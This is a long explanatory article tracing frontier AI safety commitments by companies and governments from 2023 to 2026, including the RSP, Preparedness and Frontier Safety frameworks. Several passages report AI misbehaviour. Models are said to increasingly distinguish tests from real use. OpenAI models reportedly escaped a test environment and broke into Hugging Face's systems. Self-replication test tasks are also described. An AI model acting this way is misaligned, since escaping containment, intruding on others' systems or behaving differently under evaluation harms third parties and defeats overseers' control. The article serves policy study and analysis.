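# Frontier AI safety commitments: how concern in industry and government grew, 2023 to 2026

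## Frontier models, safety promises and the people who make them

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, protect and release their most capable models, and in some cases about when they will stop building them. Companies began to make such promises in large numbers in 2023, mostly voluntarily. Some of these promises have since become law or court-enforceable agreements. Others have lapsed, or the companies have rewritten them.

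A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose means the same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and draft a contract, whereas earlier AI systems typically did a single job. Because the definition is relative, a promise about frontier models applies each year to newer and stronger systems than the ones its drafters knew.

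The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as upheaval in the labour market. The companies' commitments address only some of these risks and concentrate on two severe ones. The first is misuse, where somebody uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a cyberattack. The second is loss of control, where a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it.

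The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The fear about biological weapons is mainly that novices might get the know-how they lack from an AI model. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Those results did not demonstrate that the models were dangerous. On cyberattacks, the companies' own security analyses describe criminals and state-linked groups who already use AI tools. Concern about loss of control long rested on theory and laboratory tests. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI, has recounted the episode in detail.

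Companies usually address such dangers with if-then commitments. A company names a level of ability, called the capability threshold, and promises that once a model reaches it, certain safeguards will be in place against misuse, theft or loss of control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives an example. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. But these commitments depend on tests of a model's abilities, which have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

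### Three distinctions

Some safety promises are voluntary and others are legally binding, and OpenAI has made both kinds. It voluntarily wrote its Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this second framework.

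Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's voluntary and binding documents and judged the binding one weaker. In the voluntary document, OpenAI commits to stop further development when a model reaches critical capability in certain fields, and to work with third parties on testing. In the binding document, it "may" seek outside input, and most of the provisions cover only models deployed outside the company. The coalition takes the difference as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to whatever it left out. Another possible explanation, a more mundane one, is that a company facing fines has good reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver.

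Voluntary assurances can also gain legal weight later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances of strict control and constant oversight during testing and then ignoring or missing signs that its agents had got out. If the court accepts these allegations, a company could be held liable under ordinary business law for breaking its word on safety, without any AI statute.

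A second distinction is between unilateral promises, which hold whatever competitors do, and conditional ones, which depend on what competitors do. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which let OpenAI restructure its business, contains a unilateral promise. A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board keeps the authority to halt the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and no clause suspends that authority if a rival has already released something just as dangerous. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a conditional promise, which would limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may outstrip people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the laboratories would agree on these limits together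 and put safeguards in place before each step up.

Companies attach conditions to their safety commitments because they face a collective action problem. They might all gain if they all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. But the conditions also give every company a respectable reason to wait for the others.

Promises also differ in whether they concern procedure or outcomes. The same California agreement requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. This procedural promise is easy to check, but a company can carry out every step of a procedure and still release a dangerous model. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". That outcome is much closer to what the public cares about, but very hard to verify. Companies also have a fair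 reason to prefer procedural promises, since no single developer controls how the technology turns out. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges this in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), where she separates outcomes the company controls directly from those it can reach only with partners.

### The companies and those who check them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has controlled a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside returns to shareholders. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It published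 its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok models, produced written safety frameworks later than these three companies. By March 2025, METR's public index of such documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included both frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft.

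Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concludes that these legal forms matter very little in the end. All three companies say that they work for the benefit of humanity, but Lévesque argues that when this aim conflicts with financial interest, financial interest finally prevails, because training and running the models costs so much that the companies must keep investors willing to fund them. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

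There is some evidence on the other side. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, calls it encouraging, but adds that the committee consists of part-time board members and has no dedicated staff that outsiders can identify. It is hard to say whether the delays put OpenAI at any disadvantage without knowing which models Kolter meant or how long they were delayed.

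In government, the AI safety institutes test frontier models and study their risks. Britain's, now named the AI Security Institute, also helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the United States set up a counterpart inside its Commerce Department. State attorneys general have also mattered in OpenAI's case, because under Delaware law the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

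Outside evaluators do much of the remaining checking. METR, a nonprofit, studies, among other things, how long and complicated a task a model can finish by itself. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in both, along with the research groups Transluce and Goodfire, as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for the arrangement, covering conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These subjects suggest that the difficulty is keeping evaluators independent enough for their findings to be credible while they rely on the company for access.

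### Before 2023: GPT-2 and the Charter

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, in February 2019, before any of these arrangements existed. The company at first withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages and published the complete model that November. OpenAI decided on its own both to withhold the model and to release it, with no threshold, law or outside evaluator involved.

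Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear "misplaced" in retrospect but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each. The episode is mixed evidence on the value of such warnings. OpenAI raised an alarm over a model that turned out to be harmless, and false alarms make the next warning easier to dismiss. Yet in the same document Altman recommends caution under uncertainty, with limits loosened as evidence comes in, which roughly describes what OpenAI did in 2019.

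A year before GPT-2, OpenAI had made a far more demanding promise in its Charter. The document covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

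The clause leaves most of the hard questions open. OpenAI did not say who would judge a rival's values, who would estimate its chances, or what assistance would involve. The same document also commits the company to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough. So OpenAI promised to race until a condition was met, and it would presumably assess that condition itself. Still, OpenAI asked nothing of the rival in return, and in that respect the clause goes further than most of what companies have promised since.

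The clause still stands on paper. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware both insisted on the Charter. California's agreement with the new corporation requires it to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. Neither side can end that agreement alone, and a San Francisco court can interpret it. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the corporation would use those principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI therefore probably cannot delete the Charter, but it is much more doubtful that anyone could make the company act on the clause. The coalition Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), welcomed the renewed commitment but argued that it would bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, which it is not.

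Since then OpenAI has emphasized other language. The five principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not repeat the clause. In them he foresees periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. That would be a joint undertaking, whereas the Charter's was unilateral. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) goes too far in concluding that the company would no longer step aside, since OpenAI still had the Charter, including the clause, on its website in June. But in a policy agenda from the same month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. In September Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe its preparations for carrying it out. OpenAI is not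 known to have answered. It has probably neither withdrawn the promise nor prepared to keep it.

GPT-2 and the Charter raise two questions that recur in every later period. The first is who decides when a model is too dangerous. In 2019 the developer decided. Since then, board committees, state officials, government institutes and outside evaluators have all gained some say, but there is seldom a clear rule for what happens when they disagree.

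Another question is what a safety promise is worth when rivals do not make it. In October 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), a Chinese account of that reporting, lists them as an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the first and rejected the third. He also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for the others to agree.

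## Public warnings and the first voluntary promises, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it (Murray, 2023). Until then, mostly a small circle of researchers and philosophers had thought about whether AI might escape human control. By July 2023, the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence had reached some "surprising tables", including those in the White House and 10 Downing Street, as Price and Connelly (2023) wrote in *Nature and the Machines*.

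### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

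Most AI work would have continued during the pause. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover products already on the market and affected very few developers. But nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", as the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell complained to Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, which most researchers accepted as a fair proxy, but it did not propose a threshold.

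By March 29 more than 1,100 people had signed the letter. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the signers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed and had advised the institute's staff on the text. The count eventually passed 31,000. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added names. Musk's signature also raised suspicions. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk's xAI would soon compete with OpenAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that the campaign was not about one company.

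The institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but faced a collective action problem, which a joint public commitment would ease. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." The institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It also cited biologists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments and then met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules.

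Both answers have weaknesses. If six months is too short for a rival to catch up, it is also rather short for building new regulators and an auditing industry, which the institute conceded would take longer. The Asilomar biologists were restraining their own field, whereas most of the people who signed in 2023 were asking others to stop.

No laboratory paused. A year later, writing for the institute in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) found that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He was more encouraged by governments, citing an American executive order, a British summit and the European Union's AI Act. The open letter can't have prompted the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, and it is hard to say how much it influenced the other two. People still disagree about whether a pause would have been wise at that point.

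### The extinction statement and its critics

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed. Goudarzi (2023) put the total at more than 350. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, which helped it avoid the pause letter's problems with signatures.

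The laboratory chiefs could sign the sentence because it did not commit them to test a model, slow down or disclose anything. It was still remarkable as testimony, since the heads of three leading laboratories had now agreed in public that the technology they were building might end the human race. Critics could no longer dismiss a politician who repeated the claim as someone who had read too much science fiction.

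Critics had objected since March that such talk distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made the case most fully in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The pause letter had cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models in support. They replied that the real harms come from companies: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

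In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that if governments come to see AI as an all-powerful machine, they will compete to own it, which will attract investment and weaken the case for regulation. The editorial also argued that doomsday talk lets a rather uniform group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert.

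Both organisations behind the warnings answered that people can worry about present and future harms together. Some evidence now supports them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present threats. In the University of Zurich's announcement (2025), Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiment tested what individual readers worry about, so it can't settle *Nature*'s complaint, which was mostly about who gets invited to the discussions and where the money goes.

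Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous, because systems already in use can influence the decisions people make about both. Her argument could help resolve the dispute because it treats the severe risks as partly present.

### Eight promises to the White House

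On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). These were the companies' first joint promises to a government. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored how well the companies complied in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. The companies promised to publish information about their conduct only under the sixth commitment. Outsiders can check the other commitments only if the promised actions happen to be visible.

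| Commitment | What the companies promised | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To have their own staff and outside experts attack each major new model in search of dangers, including help with weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias | Partly. Companies report that they tested, but outsiders rarely see how hard they tried |
| 2. Information sharing | To set up or join a forum for sharing standards and information on dangerous abilities and on attempts to get round safeguards | Partly. The forum is visible; most of what members tell each other is not |
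| 3. Security of model weights | To guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff | No, short of an audit or a theft |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | To offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses | Yes. Such a programme has to be public to work |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | To watermark AI-made sound and images or record their origin, and to offer tools that detect them | Yes. Anyone can test the marks and the tools |
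| 6. Public reporting | To publish each significant new model's abilities, limits, safety tests and suitable uses | Yes as to whether a report exists, much less as to whether it is complete |
| 7. Research on societal risks | To study bias and privacy, protect children and "empower" trust and safety teams | Partly. Papers are public; a team's standing inside a company is not |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and to support education about AI | Hardly. Projects are visible, but almost any project would do |

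The third promise matters most if the fear is that a criminal or a hostile state will steal a dangerous model. It is also the hardest to check, because a detailed public account of a company's defences would help a thief. The promise covers only weights that a company has not released, so a developer that gives its models away, as Meta did, could protect the weights until release and then publish them without breaking the promise. Tim Fist, commenting for CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, thought that there should probably be guardrails on how widely a developer may distribute a model that can threaten national security, but the companies did not promise any such limits.

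The promises were also limited in scope. The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples, so they excluded the models people were using at the time. The White House also left it unclear whether the frontier would move. If it stayed where it was in July 2023, nearly every important model since then has been covered, but if it moved with each release, these promises would never apply to a company that always came second. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead set the threshold at each company's own best model. That made more sense for a firm like Adobe or Salesforce, which might never have built anything stronger than GPT-4.

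None of the eight commitments required a company to stop if it found a danger. A company could test a model, find that it helped novices make a biological weapon, report the finding as agreed and still release the model without breaking any of them. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

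### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which made parts of the first three promises a legal duty. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if the finished product had safeguards.

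A company had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the training process, who held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests. The government, but not the public, could therefore examine what outsiders could least check under the July promises.

Until the department worked out something better, the duty applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the line was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, with their location, if the machines could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. The two thresholds fit together. Such a cluster, running flat out, would reach the main threshold in

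$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity and take longer.

The Future of Life Institute had suggested this kind of measure in March. Its main advantage is that a company can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is an imperfect measure of danger. As developers learn to get more ability out of the same computation, a new model below the threshold can be as dangerous as an earlier one above it. The order allowed for this by requiring the department to update the conditions regularly.

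The duty was also limited. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report results only from relevant tests it had conducted, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised this choice, noting that much of the concern behind the order was about broader matters such as discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs. The criticism is somewhat persuasive about the order as a whole, but less so about the reporting duty, which mostly concerned weapons, cyberattacks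 and the security of the models. Biden relied on another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for separate rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Using existing statutes let him act within months and without Congress, but it also let a successor undo the order just as fast, as President Donald Trump did in January 2025.

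### Bletchley Park and the first safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Getting both the United States and China to join was probably the summit's most notable achievement.

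The governments wrote of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, but did not use the word "extinction". They also called it urgent to deal with bias, privacy and fairness, so the text at least included the concerns of those who criticized doomsday talk. They were vaguer about action, and nobody accepted a deadline or a limit on any model. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, "collaborating as appropriate". They also encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities.

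A smaller group went somewhat further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments and the European Union met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's new xAI to discuss testing the next generation of models. China was not included. The participants accepted that models need testing both before and after release, and the governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outside evaluations take place. This was new, because under the White House commitments each company had chosen its own testers. But the statement did not oblige any company to hand over a model, or set out what would happen if a model failed.

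Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do its share of the testing. The institute's first task was to prepare an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, some of which companies expected to release in 2024. The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute at the summit and placed it inside NIST. Biden's order had just given NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming. Both institutes still depended on the companies to give them access to models before release.

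## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2024

On September 19, 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training, or hold back a finished model, whenever its models became too capable for it to make them safe. The White House commitments had included no such promise. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, with originating the general approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to have one.

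### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasoning to the governments at Bletchley in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023). He said that AI improves at a fairly predictable rate as computing power grows, but that developers find it very hard to predict when a particular skill will appear. A company can therefore say what it will do if the skill appears, but not when it will need stronger protection.

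Anthropic built its promise around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 is for harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and thought that other leading models probably belonged there too. These models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic likened its approach to "building the airplane while flying it", as it left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

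The commitment has five steps, illustrated here with help making biological weapons, the first danger Anthropic worked on. The first step is to name the dangerous ability. Anthropic was concerned only with catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could clearly cause one.

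The company then has to decide how much help is too much, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. Anthropic set the ASL-3 threshold where access to the model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which Claude could help people make weapons because a rival's model already did.

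The word "substantially" set no numerical threshold, and Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts which abilities would count. It had got further with the other ASL-3 danger, a model that can copy itself and survive without human help. It listed five trial tasks for this danger and expected each to take a human expert two to eight hours. One required the model to write a program that would spread an AI agent across a network of barely protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the warning level if it passed at least half of the tasks.

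Developers have to test models during training, because a thief could steal a dangerous model before its release. Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. Tests for biological risks had to measure the model's knowledge even if it refused dangerous requests, because Anthropic estimated that a thief could almost certainly train away the refusals for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

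Anthropic also designed the tests to trigger early, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose that the dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of $C$. The test should then trigger at $C/6$. In the worst case, a model sits just below that level at one test and grows fourfold before the next one, which takes it to

$$4 \times \frac{C}{6} = \frac{2C}{3}.$$

The second test would still catch the model before it reached $C$. The model could grow by another half before it became dangerous, so training could continue while the testers worked. But this holds only if the test triggers at a sixth of $C$, and nobody had a good way to confirm that.

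If the test triggers, the company applies the matching safety level. ASL-3 includes two sets of safeguards. Containment measures must make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model's weights, and ensure that a state could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures must stop leading experts from extracting seriously useful help with a biological weapon, even after dozens of hours of trying, when all the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic could therefore sell a model that contained dangerous knowledge, provided that nobody could extract it. It could also give vetted users, such as cancer researchers, access to biological abilities that it withheld from everyone else. Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

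The fifth step is a pause in training. If the containment measures were not ready when the test triggered, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too sensitive, it could write a better one and resume training once its board had approved the change. If the model was close to the danger threshold, training would stay stopped until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. If only the deployment measures were missing, Anthropic could keep training but could not use the model, even inside the company. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, without which the other commitments would not be very credible.

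People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on this kind of commitment. Someone confident that models will never give terrorists much help gives up little by promising to stop if they do. The weakness is that the same company writes the test, grades it and decides whether it was too sensitive, when a pause would cost the company a great deal of money.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed

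Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, the company grades each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI grades the model once without safeguards and once with them. It may release the model only if the grade with safeguards is medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade is high or lower.

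OpenAI would grade a model high if it meaningfully helped somebody who had taken only an introductory university course create a known biological threat. OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards had brought the grade down to medium, and it would have to tighten security against theft. But it could continue training the model unless the grade reached critical, for instance because the model enabled people with no training to create a known threat, or an expert to invent a pathogen that could kill millions. Even then, work to make the model safer could continue. Anthropic, by contrast, would probably have put a model that OpenAI graded high for this reason at ASL-3, and stopped training it if the security was not ready.

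Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the document had exceeded expectations. But he thought that OpenAI had set the critical thresholds too high and that the framework depended on the company honouring its spirit. His concern about the thresholds was reasonable, because OpenAI's definition of critical autonomy includes a model that can copy itself out of the company's systems, and by then it may be too late to stop it. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025.

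Google DeepMind announced its safety framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The *Frontier Safety Framework* has seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model reaches one of the two biosecurity thresholds if it significantly helps a non-expert develop a known threat, and the other if it helps someone with a doctorate develop a new and very severe one. Google DeepMind also described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models. It admitted that nobody yet knew how to build the highest level of protection.

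Google DeepMind had largely set out the conditions for action but had not decided which safeguards went with which threshold. It aimed to put the framework into practice by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks arrived, and it left the danger of a model acting against its own developers for a later version. Its testing schedule was also looser. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with warnings set to trigger at least a sixfold increase before the dangerous threshold. In the worst case, a model could reach that threshold just as the next test began.

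| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | ASL-3: a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Four grades, from low to critical, in each of four fields | Seven Critical Capability Levels in four fields |
| When to test | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough | Every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (aim) |
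| Safeguards | Fixed measures for security and for release, as far as ASL-3 | Tighter security from "high" upwards; other measures to suit the case | Graded measures, not yet matched to thresholds |
| Who decides | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy; the board approves changes to it | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No named person or body |
| Must development stop? | Yes, if security for the next level is not ready | Only if the risk is still critical with safeguards in place | Not necessarily; Google DeepMind may use "additional protocols" instead |

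The last two rows matter most in practice. OpenAI was the clearest about who had authority. A Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company made recommendations, the chief executive decided, and the board could overrule the chief executive. OpenAI added that its leaders could decide without the advisory group, so the group could not hold up a release by failing to agree.

Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level too early, it would pause development or release "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Both options were meant to keep a model from crossing a threshold without protections in place, but a company under pressure to release will usually prefer more testing to a pause. A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak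 and unambitious*. The framework's commitment to stop was the weakest of the three, though the title seems harsh for a first draft that Google DeepMind called exploratory.

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

The governments of Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the first day of the second international AI summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that signed. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

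The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the three main duties the companies took on. Each company would define thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" that model. The signatories also restated the eight White House commitments in the same order and in much the same words.

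The last duty, a promise to stop, was stronger than anything the companies had promised together before. It made no exception for what competitors do. It covered development as well as release, so on its face it went further than what Google DeepMind had published four days earlier.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own risk thresholds, with some input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company that set its threshold high enough would never have to stop developing or deploying a model. The signatories could also change their approach as the science developed, provided that they published the change and their reasons. That flexibility was sensible, given how little anyone knew about testing, but it allowed a company to weaken its framework without breaking the commitments.

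A shared set of thresholds would have closed part of this gap. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the end of the summit to develop such thresholds together, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. But this was only an agreement to work on thresholds, and the companies' deadline was nine months away.

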